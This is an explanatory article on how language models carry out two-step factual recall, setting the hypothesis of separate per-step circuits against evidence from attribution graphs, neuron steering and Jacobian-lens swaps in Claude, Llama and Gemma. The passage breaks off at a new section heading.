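# How language models carry out multi-step reasoning: separate circuits for each step, and computation that does not divide that way

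## Transformers, circuits and the hypothesis of one circuit per step

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a capable model answers "Austin". This answer depends on two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, but the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Models can write out their steps before they answer, which is called chain of thought. When they do not, the network has to connect Dallas to Austin within the computation that produces the next word.

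Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study this computation by examining and altering the numbers a network produces as it runs. One working hypothesis is that the network performs the two steps in order, with one set of parts getting from Dallas to Texas and another getting from Texas to Austin. The network may instead reach Austin without using Texas, do both steps at once, or spread each step so widely that no part of the network is specific to that step. Telling these possibilities apart requires some vocabulary and care about what each kind of experiment can show.

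### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A vector has hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. Each layer has two components, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

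Attention moves information between token positions. Each block has many attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, takes a small slice of the vector at each, and adds the weighted mixture to the vector at the current position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that separate sets of parameters determine where a head copies from and what it copies. In the Dallas sentence, a head at the final word "is" might attend to "Dallas" and copy information about its location.

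An MLP works on one position at a time. It projects the position's vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back down. The entries in the larger space are the MLP's neurons. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that MLPs transform information and recall facts, so they are a natural place to look for the link from Dallas to Texas.

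Neither component overwrites the vector it reads. Each adds its output to it, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, accordingly write the vector at a given position after layer i as a running sum:

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here a(i) is the output of attention at layer i, m(i) is the output of the MLP, and r(0) is the token's initial vector. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the final layer, the model converts the last sum into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the most likely to come next.

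Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it, so a result from layer 10 is available in layer 30 even if no layer in between uses it. A chain of separate steps needs a place like this, where the first step can leave its result for the second. But many neurons share the channel's limited dimensions. One MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one, and the layers above contain just as many neurons.

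### Features, circuits and ways of testing them

An activation is the set of numbers at some point in the network during one run. Recognisable concepts tend to appear in activations as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) repeats the standard example from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. A direction that stands for a concept in this way is called a feature. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing a feature must change the model's behaviour with respect to its concept. They list concepts that no single direction captures, and they treat the idea that concepts are directions as an approximation that holds in some settings.

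A channel can hold more features than it has dimensions by storing them along overlapping directions, which is called superposition. In 2022 experiments, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, they stored more than two. Superposition causes interference, so when one feature is active, others that share its dimensions look slightly active too.

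A circuit is a small subset of a model's parts, together with the connections between them, that accounts for a behaviour. The parts may be attention heads, neurons or features. Arora and colleagues study one for grammatical agreement, the behaviour of continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". To test a proposed circuit they use ablation, which removes a part's contribution by setting it to zero or, as here, to its average over many texts. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how far the model still prefers "are". Faithfulness compares that preference with the full model's:

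faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Suppose the full model prefers "are" by 5 points and a fully ablated one prefers it by 1. If a circuit prefers it by 4.6 when the rest of the model is ablated, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. Completeness is the same ratio with the circuit ablated and the rest kept, and it is 0 for a perfect circuit. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons had a faithfulness close to 1 and a completeness close to 0, averaged over four agreement tasks.

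Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits that reproduce an ability across a set of questions from circuits that trace how the model answered one prompt. Even an accurate circuit of the second kind may not show whether the same parts do the same work on other prompts.

Ablation is blunt because an activation carries several pieces of information at once. In "The Colosseum is in", it may carry the fact that the sentence is English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Patching is more selective because it leaves whatever two prompts have in common unchanged. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves an activation, and writes it over the corresponding activation while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the scores move from "Rome" towards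 "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the sentence names.

Patching can run in either direction. Copying an activation from a working run into a failing one shows whether it is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying one from a failing run into a working one shows whether the behaviour needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. If an output needs both A and B (an AND gate), restoring A alone does not recover the output, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either A or B is enough (an OR gate), restoring A alone recovers the output, but corrupting A alone has no effect. Parts that depend on each other in series behave like an AND gate, and parts that duplicate each other behave like an OR gate.

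### The hypothesis

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, set the hypothesis out formally before they dispute it. Each factual step, or hop, takes an entity eᵢ and a relation rᵢ and yields the next entity:

eᵢ₊₁ = Fᵢ(eᵢ, rᵢ)

In this formula, r is a relation, not the residual stream. For the Dallas question, e₀ is Dallas, r₀ is "state containing", e₁ is Texas, r₁ is "capital of" and e₂ is Austin. Texas is the intermediate result, or "bridge entity" in the literature on facts.

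So far the formula describes only the facts, so any model that answers correctly fits it. The hypothesis adds three claims about the inside of the model: each Fᵢ has its own set of parts, called a step circuit; these circuits are ordered by depth, with the one for F₀ below the one for F₁; and eᵢ passes from one circuit to the next through the residual stream. Liu and colleagues call a slightly weaker version, in which each Fᵢ occupies a subset of the layers, "hop-aligned circuits".

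Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so no position before "Dallas" can contain an answer about Dallas. On a sequential route, an MLP in a lower layer could add a Texas feature to the residual stream at "Dallas". An attention head would then carry the feature to the final position, "is", where components in higher layers would combine it with "capital" and add a feature for Austin. On a direct route, the model would get from "Dallas" and "capital" to Austin without using Texas, perhaps because Dallas and Austin appear together so often in its training text. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, collects cases in which models take such shortcuts.

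The idea came from much simpler networks. The research programme began with image classifiers, and the 2021 framework extended it to language models, but covered only transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. Its best-known discovery was the induction head, a mechanism for continuing repeated sequences. If "Barack Obama" has occurred earlier in a text, a later "Barack" should lead to "Obama". One head marks each token with the token that came before it. A head in the next layer finds the token whose mark matches the current token, and copies it. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. The two steps therefore had separate parts, arranged in order of depth and connected by the residual stream. However, the steps were only matching and copying, and involved no knowledge of the world.

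In 2023 researchers began to look for larger structures. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues asked whether a model's attention weights reveal the tree of steps that leads from premises to conclusion. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model with 12 layers, to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. A simple classifier could tell from the attention weights which numbers were among the k smallest, and which of those was the answer. It scored between 88 and 98 at identifying the answer for every k tested above 1, on a scale where 0 is the score for a randomly initialised network and 100 is perfect. The classifier could identify the k smallest numbers from the bottom layers, but could not reliably identify the answer until layer 10. LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, showed a similar order on short logic problems. The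 useful statements could be identified by layer 2, and the inference from them emerged in the middle layers.

A model may not use the information found in its attention weights, so Hou and colleagues also pruned heads from GPT-2. Removing the 10 per cent of heads that focused most sharply on numbers of a particular size cut accuracy substantially, whereas removing 40 per cent of those that focused on position in the list had little effect. This is causal evidence, but only for one small model on one artificial task. The trees were also shallow, mostly a single inference deep, and in LLaMA the signal for useful statements weakened as distractions were added, from about 45 with four statements to about 9 with twenty-four. Nor does a sequence of stages show that each step has its own circuit, since the same parts of the model could contribute to several stages.

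*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) gives a cleaner example. It studies a small network trained from scratch to find paths through trees. The network climbs from the goal towards the root one level per layer. In 2026, Pan and colleagues summarised much of the literature as evidence for a staged process in which models compute and transform intermediate results layer by layer. Liu and colleagues object that this evidence comes largely from two-hop questions in fixed templates, or from models trained on artificial chains.

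### Five predictions

If the strict hypothesis is right, an experimenter who opens up a model while it answers the Dallas question should find the following.

1. *Decoding.* Some activation contains Texas in a form that a method can read out.
2. *Order.* Texas becomes readable at a lower layer than Austin.
3. *Replacement.* Exchanging Texas for California inside the model, with the question unchanged, turns the answer into Sacramento.
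4. *Selective damage.* Ablating the parts for the first step stops the model from finding the state, and so from answering the Dallas question, but it can still complete "The capital of Texas is". Ablating the parts for the second step does the reverse.
5. *Reuse.* The parts that lead from Dallas to Texas do the same when the question concerns the governor of the state containing Dallas, and the parts for "capital of" also operate when a question names Texas outright.

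These kinds of evidence differ in what they would establish. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) ranks evidence on a ladder borrowed from the theory of causation. Associations are on the lowest rung, and include the success of a probe, a small classifier trained to read a concept off an activation. Interventions are higher, and evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. Evidence from decoding and order belongs on the lowest rung, even when the decoding uses a newer method like the Jacobian lens, which reads an activation as the words it inclines the model to say.

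Successful decoding is therefore weak support. A model may represent Texas whenever the word "Dallas" appears, whether the question is about the weather or capitals, without using that representation. Decoding may also misdescribe what the model represents. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) imagines a network with one neuron for each combination of shape and colour. A probe for "red" would succeed by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, although the network has no feature for red. Failed decoding is ambiguous too, because the method may assume the wrong format. Both problems also affect evidence about the order of steps, since the layer where a concept becomes readable may not be the layer where the model computes it.

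Replacement is a much stronger test of the sequential route. Many interventions can spoil an answer, but it is hard to see why inserting California would produce Sacramento unless later parts of the model take a state as input and return its capital. However, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that patching along a chosen direction can have the intended effect even when the model does not normally use that direction. The direction may mix two unrelated components, one that differs between the two prompts but affects nothing downstream, and one that can affect the output but normally plays no part in distinguishing the prompts. Patching the mixture then activates a path that the model was not using.

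Even a perfect replacement result does not settle whether the steps have separate circuits. A model could use one large, undivided group of neurons to produce Texas and then, in higher layers, to help produce Austin, with every neuron also used for unrelated tasks. This model would pass the tests of decoding, order and replacement. Only selective damage and reuse can distinguish steps that merely happen in sequence from steps that each have their own circuit. These two tests are harder to run because they require several tasks and a prior claim about which parts of the model belong to which step.

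Reuse of circuits has two complications. First, the circuits for two tasks may look different without differing in any important way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, small variations of the input led a discovery algorithm to find circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable in function. Second, the hypothesis itself makes perfect reuse difficult, because it requires steps to run in order of depth while each part of the model stays at a fixed depth. The step from city to state comes first in "the state containing Dallas", but in "the state containing the city where the author was born" it must wait for another step, and the layers that perform it may already have run. Either the earlier step must finish in low enough layers, or the model needs a second copy of the city-to-state step in higher ones.

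Agreement among several kinds of test is stronger evidence than the result of any one test. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for evidence that patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and all these results hold on examples that were not used to find the circuit.

### Four senses of "distributed"

Critics of the hypothesis often call the computation distributed. The word covers at least four situations, and they conflict with different predictions.

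The model may compute the answer through a sequential route and a direct route in parallel. Texas would still be decodable, and its step circuit could still serve other questions. But replacing Texas with California would only partly work, because the direct route would still support Austin. The model would also still answer the Dallas question after selective damage to the first step. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the knowledge for the first hop. The prediction about order could also fail, because the direct route may activate Austin before the sequential route has reached Texas.

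A single step may instead be spread over layers and token positions, with Texas accumulating at "Dallas", at "is" and at places in between. The steps may then have no clear order, since there may be no layer at which one has ended and the next has not begun. Replacing Texas at a single place would also fail, because the other places would still hold it, though patching all of them together might work. Decoding would fail only if no single activation held enough information to identify Texas. The step could still be selectively damaged and reused if its scattered parts work for that step and no other, but a "circuit" of that kind may no longer be small.

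The oldest sense concerns many overlapping neurons or directions, and Barez and colleagues trace it to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. Olah argues that it conflates two arrangements, composition and superposition. In composition, a network represents a green square by combining a feature for green with a feature for square. This is compatible with the hypothesis because each feature can still be read separately. In superposition, unrelated concepts share neurons, so four neurons can encode sixteen coloured shapes, as four bits can encode sixteen numbers. Superposition prevents selective damage at the level of neurons, because ablating the neurons that represent Texas also damages whatever else they represent. It can also create a false appearance of reuse when two tasks share neurons but no function. Decoding, order and replacement can all still hold if the experimenter works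 with directions. A model may thus have a circuit for each step when described in features, even if its individual neurons look entangled.

Finally, the model may hold redundant copies of a step. This mainly makes selective damage less reliable as a test, because when one copy is ablated another can still carry out the step. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this kind of behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling simple facts. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches parts off at random during training, so dropout cannot explain the compensation. The compensation was incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda put it at roughly 70 per cent of the lost contribution, so ablating the original part usually still has a visible effect, though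 a smaller one than it should. Replacement can also fail if the patch reaches one copy and misses the other, but redundancy does not affect decoding or order.

Redundancy of this sort can in principle be detected. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first removes a known circuit, then looks for parts that have become important in its absence. This reveals backups that no test of the intact model would find. It is still unclear how common such backups are. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models and repeated the same search. The best substitutes recovered almost none of the behaviour, though the search could have missed a substitute made up of a much larger set of connections.

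## Two-step factual recall: from Dallas to Texas to Austin

The best-known test of the hypothesis uses the Dallas question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. The model answered "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether it worked out Texas on the way or had memorised the answer from a similar sentence. They concluded that it did both, using a two-step path through Texas and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

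The evidence starts from an attribution graph, which maps how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. How much the graph can show depends on how researchers draw it.

### How to build an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), describes the method. Superposition makes a map of individual neurons hard to read, so the method begins by training a second, more readable network to imitate the model's MLPs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) had proposed the transcoder for this purpose in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder is a wider MLP that approximates the original MLP's output while keeping nearly all of its own units at zero on any given token. The active units often correspond to recognisable concepts, and researchers treat them as features.

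Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x(i) is the residual stream at layer i, the features at that layer take the values

f(i) = JumpReLU(E(i) x(i))

where E(i) is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every entry below a threshold to zero. The estimate of the MLP's output at layer i adds up what the features from all layers up to i contribute, through further learned matrices D:

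m̂(i) = D(1→i) f(1) + D(2→i) f(2) + … + D(i→i) f(i)

Training brings each estimate m̂(i) close to the true output m(i) and penalizes using many features at once. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

Substituting these estimates for the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model, which is a fairly rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the prompts. The test used only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

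To study a particular prompt, researchers correct the copy so that it reproduces the original model's output exactly. They fix where each attention head attends, and the scaling factors that normalise the activations, at their values from the original run. At every layer and token position, they also add an "error node", which is the difference between the true MLP output and the copy's estimate. Because these corrections guarantee that the outputs match, the match is not evidence that the copy and the original reach the answer in the same way.

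With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another becomes simple arithmetic. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = f(s) × w(s→t)

where f(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) sums all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the attention heads that do not pass through another MLP. The total input to t is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a Dallas feature with activation 3 has a weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature, a "state" feature with activation 2 has a weight of 0.2, and an error node contributes −0.1. The Texas feature then receives 1.5 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.8, most of it from Dallas, and it comes on if its threshold is below 1.8.

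This simplicity limits what the graph can explain. It shows what an attention head carried from "Dallas" to "is", but not why the head attended to "Dallas". Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there.

About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning algorithm removes nodes and edges that have little direct or indirect influence on the output. At the default settings, it cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. Researchers then work by hand, reading the texts on which each feature is most active, labelling it, and grouping features that play a similar role on this prompt into "supernodes". This can take one to two hours per graph, according to *LLMs Can Annotate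 Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026).

### The graph for the Dallas prompt

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues grouped the features under the labels "Dallas", "state", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The features within a group differ more than these labels suggest. The "capital" group includes four features that respond most strongly to the exact English word, one that responds to phrases for it in several other languages, and one that is active on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province. The features in the "Texas" group each respond to a more specific Texas-related context, and the researchers judged that together they stand for the state. One "say Austin" feature is active on landmarks in central Texas, but it is in that group because it strongly raises the score of the token "Austin".

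In the graph, the Dallas features and, to a lesser extent, the "state" features activate the Texas features. In parallel, the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features, which raise the scores of capital cities in general. The Texas and "say a capital" features then raise Austin's score, partly directly and partly by activating the "say Austin" features.

This differs slightly from the hypothesis, in which the second-step circuit takes in Texas and returns its capital. Part of the second step can run before the first has finished, because the "capital" branch does not depend on Texas. The branches meet near the output, where Austin scores highest because it is both in Texas and a capital. Texas is still a real intermediate result, since the "capital" branch alone does not favor Austin over Sacramento.

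The graph also has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues describe it as a shortcut that coexists with two-step reasoning, but it could be an artefact of the transcoder. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong post, describes tests on a toy model with known circuits. The transcoder could rewrite a deep chain of steps as a sum of single-step connections, and common sparsity penalties favoured this. Because a feature in a low layer can write to every later layer, one in the Dallas case might supply directly what the real model produces only by way of Texas.

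The edge is therefore weak evidence for a direct route. The same bias makes the Texas step somewhat more credible, because it tends to remove intermediate steps rather than add false ones.

### Inhibiting and exchanging features in Claude

The description so far is of the replacement model. To test the original model, Claude, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues settled on their feature labels and groups before intervening. They then inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values, a stronger intervention than ablation.

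- Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. The model then named the capitals of other states.
- Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged.
- Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to continue with something other than a capital.

The researchers put most weight on changes in the model's answer because the changes in features are weaker evidence than they look. The technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects below that layer must agree with the graph.

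In the most informative of these experiments, the researchers swapped the intermediate result. They built a second graph for the same question about Oakland and found its California features. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". They could substitute other places too, but those that were not US states needed a stronger intervention. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such places fit less naturally into the circuit the prompt had activated.

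This successful replacement is strong evidence for the sequential route, but it is weak evidence about how strong the direct route is. If the experimenters activate the California features strongly enough, those features can outweigh whatever Dallas contributes directly, so the experimenters could have missed even a substantial shortcut.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues also chose the Dallas example, like their other published examples, from their successes. Attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts. One graph of the Dallas prompt cannot show how often Claude answers such questions in two steps.

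### The same question in the neurons of Llama

Arora and colleagues looked for the same circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without training a transcoder. They wrote 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and traced the model's own MLP neurons. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. They computed the gradient in a version of the model that replaces nonlinear operations with linear ones. They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5 per cent of the combined logits of the five most likely tokens, and excluded 12 neurons by hand.

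This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. Each already had a description, the best of 20 that a language model had written. Arora and colleagues picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. They found it striking that these groups matched the ones in the Claude study, since the model and the units of analysis were both different.

The groups are less striking because the researchers sorted the neurons knowing which categories the earlier study had found, and they set aside 234 of the 257. Some of the group assignments are also debatable. Of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so someone else might have put both under "Texas". One of the three "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

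Steering gives firmer evidence. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations of each group by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's top prediction. Steering any group except "state" changed the prediction in the expected way. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. The "state" group may have had no effect because "Dallas" is enough for the model to retrieve Texas, or because other neurons serve the same function.

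This was a lenient test, because the researchers chose the multiplier separately for each group. It shows that some multiplier produces the expected change, but not that the group has a large effect at its normal strength.

Another experiment avoids part of this problem by using the same neuron for all 50 questions. The neuron is in layer 23, has the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group, and is described as *the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals*. Arora and colleagues varied its activation from zero to twice the normal value. For most of the questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

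They read the switch as evidence that the step from state to capital happens inside the model. It does suggest that the model has the state available when it produces its answer, and that a small part of the network leads it to choose the capital instead. However, "Texas" is also a natural second choice after a question about a state and Dallas, whether or not the model normally uses Texas to find Austin.

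*ADAG* (2026), a follow-up from the same team, replaces sorting by hand with automatic clustering. On the Dallas question, steering the cluster labelled "capital city first token" gives "Texas" a probability of 93 per cent. Steering any one of eight other clusters leaves "Austin" as the top answer, with a probability between 88 and 97 per cent. Automatic clustering can therefore find the same switch from capital to state, but many of the clusters that the tracing picks out have little effect individually.

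### Replications on open models

Outsiders cannot repeat the original experiment on Claude because Anthropic does not release its weights, but several groups have rebuilt the method for open models. The public *circuit-tracer* library computes attribution graphs and lets users set any feature to any value to see how the output changes. It first supported Google's Gemma-2-2B and a small Llama model, and later added Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

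Lindsey, Ameisen, Nanda and colleagues (2025) report in their joint review, *The Circuits Research Landscape*, that the replications reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense but had uninterpretable components and missing pieces. In many cases, error nodes took up so much of the graph that researchers could not trace the important circuits. They also call attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin on one occasion, but does not directly show how the model stores and retrieves facts.

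Patel and colleagues built graphs for 100 two-step capital questions in Gemma-2-2B, half with a US state as the intermediate result and half with a country. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, read a description of each feature and sorted the features into groups. It produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, a human reviewer found suitable features that GPT-5 mini had failed to group. In the third, the pruned graph contained no such features.

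Suppressing the intermediate group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling the group's activation raised it. This held for questions Gemma answered correctly and for those it got wrong, so some wrong answers may come from an intermediate result that is present but too weak.

These graphs used single-layer transcoders, whose features cannot write to later layers, so they avoid the particular distortion shown in the toy model. The groups may still make the hypothesis look better supported than it is. GPT-5 mini's input included the question and Gemma's three most likely answers, from which it could easily infer the intermediate place, and this may have influenced what it grouped together. Suppression and amplification are also weaker tests than replacement.

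In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) ran a replacement test on another Gemma model, Gemma-3-4B-it, without using feature groups. They used the Jacobian lens to find a direction in the residual stream for each state. To replace Texas with California, they removed the part of the activation at "Dallas" that lay along the Texas direction and added four times that amount along the California direction, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

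The model answered only 25 of 46 US questions correctly, and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere in the world. Most of its errors stopped halfway, as when it gave "Florida" for the question about Tampa. Zahedi and colleagues ran their edits on questions that it had answered correctly:

| Edit at the city's token | US questions | World questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the state or country | 92% | 98% |
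| Exchange the city | 65% | 85% |

The figures are the share of pairs in which the model gave the capital that matched the edit. Random edits never succeeded. Swapping the city worked less well than swapping the state, which suggests that later computation uses the state. If the model went straight from the city to the capital, swapping the city should have worked at least as well.

### The five predictions

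*Replacement* has the best support. Getting Sacramento once in Claude could have been luck, but the edits to Gemma worked on nearly all the pairs, using the same strength for each and no hand-picked features. The edits don't show how large any direct route is, because a state written in at four times the original amount could override it.

*Decoding* holds in all three model families. Researchers found Texas represented in Claude's features, in Llama's neurons and, using the Jacobian lens, in Gemma's residual stream. In Gemma, a typical US state became readable at the city's token by layer 7 of 34.

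It is harder to tell whether the model finds the state or country before the capital. At the last token of the prompt, Zahedi and colleagues could read the state at an earlier layer than the capital in 92 per cent of US questions. For world questions, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77 per cent of cases, which looks like a memorised shortcut. Yet swapping in a different country at the city's token changed the answer almost every time. The two results are compatible if the model uses the country at the city's token and the country need not appear at the last one.

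In the US experiment, by contrast, swapping one state for another at the last token produced the new state's capital in at most 8 per cent of pairs. The "Texas" that appears there before "Austin" may therefore play no part in producing that answer.

The evidence partly supports the *selective damage* prediction. In Claude, inhibiting "Dallas" left the "say a capital" features largely intact, and inhibiting "capital" left the "Texas" features largely intact, although the method of intervention guarantees some of this. In Llama, the switch from "Austin" to "Texas" also looks like damage to the second step that spares the first. But all these interventions were made on the two-step question, so they don't test whether a model with a disabled first step can still complete "The capital of Texas is", which the prediction also requires.

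There is some evidence that models *reuse* their "capital" components across questions. One of Claude's "capital" features is also active on the question about Guangdong, which names the province outright, and a single Llama neuron affected the answer to most of the 50 questions. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared circuits for several pairs of questions, including the Dallas and Oakland versions. It reports a transfer rate of 64 per cent for early features, at layer 6 on average. Later features, at layer 16 on average, specialised in promoting particular outputs.

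Here the model reuses general parts across different cities. Testing whether it also uses the parts that lead from Dallas to Texas for other questions would require a question such as "Who is the governor of the state containing Dallas?"

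## How one step hands its result to the next

The edits to Gemma showed that later parts of a network can take in a state and return its capital. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked at how Anthropic's Claude models generally pass one step's result to the next. They found that intermediate results are often directions tied to particular words, and that these directions, though a small part of the residual stream, carry most of a result's influence on the answer.

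### The Jacobian lens

For this they developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Zahedi and colleagues borrowed. It estimates which words a small change to the residual stream, at one layer and one token, would make the model more likely to produce at that position or later in the text.

The residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t is a vector, h(ℓ, t). The Jacobian ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t) is a table of how sensitive the final-layer vector at position t′ is to h(ℓ, t). The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in h(final, t′) changes as the j-th number in h(ℓ, t) changes.

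The Jacobian from a single prompt would be misleading. On the Dallas prompt, strengthening the Texas direction raises "Austin", because the prompt asks for a capital. In a passage about the oil industry it would raise other words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over a thousand passages of ordinary text, over every starting position t, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ]

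The uses to which particular contexts put Texas mostly average out, which leaves its general tendency to make the model say "Texas". The result is one matrix per layer. To read an activation h, one multiplies it by this matrix and treats the product as if it were the final-layer vector:

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, W is the unembedding matrix that converts a final-layer vector into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The readout is a ranked list of tokens. Each row of W J(ℓ) is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token and is called that token's J-lens vector.

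Two older methods differ from the J-lens only in the matrix they use. The logit lens leaves J out and applies W directly to h, which works in the upper layers but tends to give meaningless fragments in lower ones. The tuned lens trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's output. On a question with the answer "red" and the intermediate result Mars, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. (Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of depth, from 0 to 100.) A lens trained to predict the answer is poorly suited to finding intermediate results. On two-hop questions, ablating the intermediate result's J-lens vector disturbed the output about twice as much as ablating the corresponding direction from either older lens.

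### The J-space and the coordinate swap

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, so weighted sums of J-lens vectors can usually express any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can express with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the point in this set closest to it. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, this component never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations.

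The limit of 25 is roughly where adding another J-lens vector improves the approximation no more than a random direction would. It overstates how many separate ideas fit. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far ranked in the top 25 at any comma, counting all the relevant layers together, and only one or two did in a single layer.

To test whether the model uses what the lens reads, Gurnee and colleagues exchange one concept for another. Let the columns of a matrix V be the J-lens vectors for the source and the target, such as "spider" and "ant". The coordinates

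c = V†h

are the amounts of the two vectors that together come closest to h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. If σ exchanges the two coordinates, the edited activation is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

For example, a residual stream might have three dimensions, where "spider" is (1, 0, 0), "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h is (3.6, 0.8, 2). The second number in h can only come from "ant", and 0.8 is one unit of it. That unit also supplies 0.6 of the first number, which leaves 3 units of "spider". So c is (3, 1), σ(c) is (1, 3), and σ(c) − c is (−2, 2). Removing two units of "spider" and adding two of "ant" changes h by (−0.8, 1.6, 0), so h′ is (2.8, 2.4, 2).

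The third number stays at 2, and everything else in the activation that lies outside the two vectors is also unchanged. The pseudoinverse matters because the vectors overlap. Projecting h onto "ant" would give 2.8, most of which comes from "spider". A double-strength swap adds twice the change, which takes the coordinates to −1 and 5, further than an ordinary swap could.

### Swapping the intermediate result

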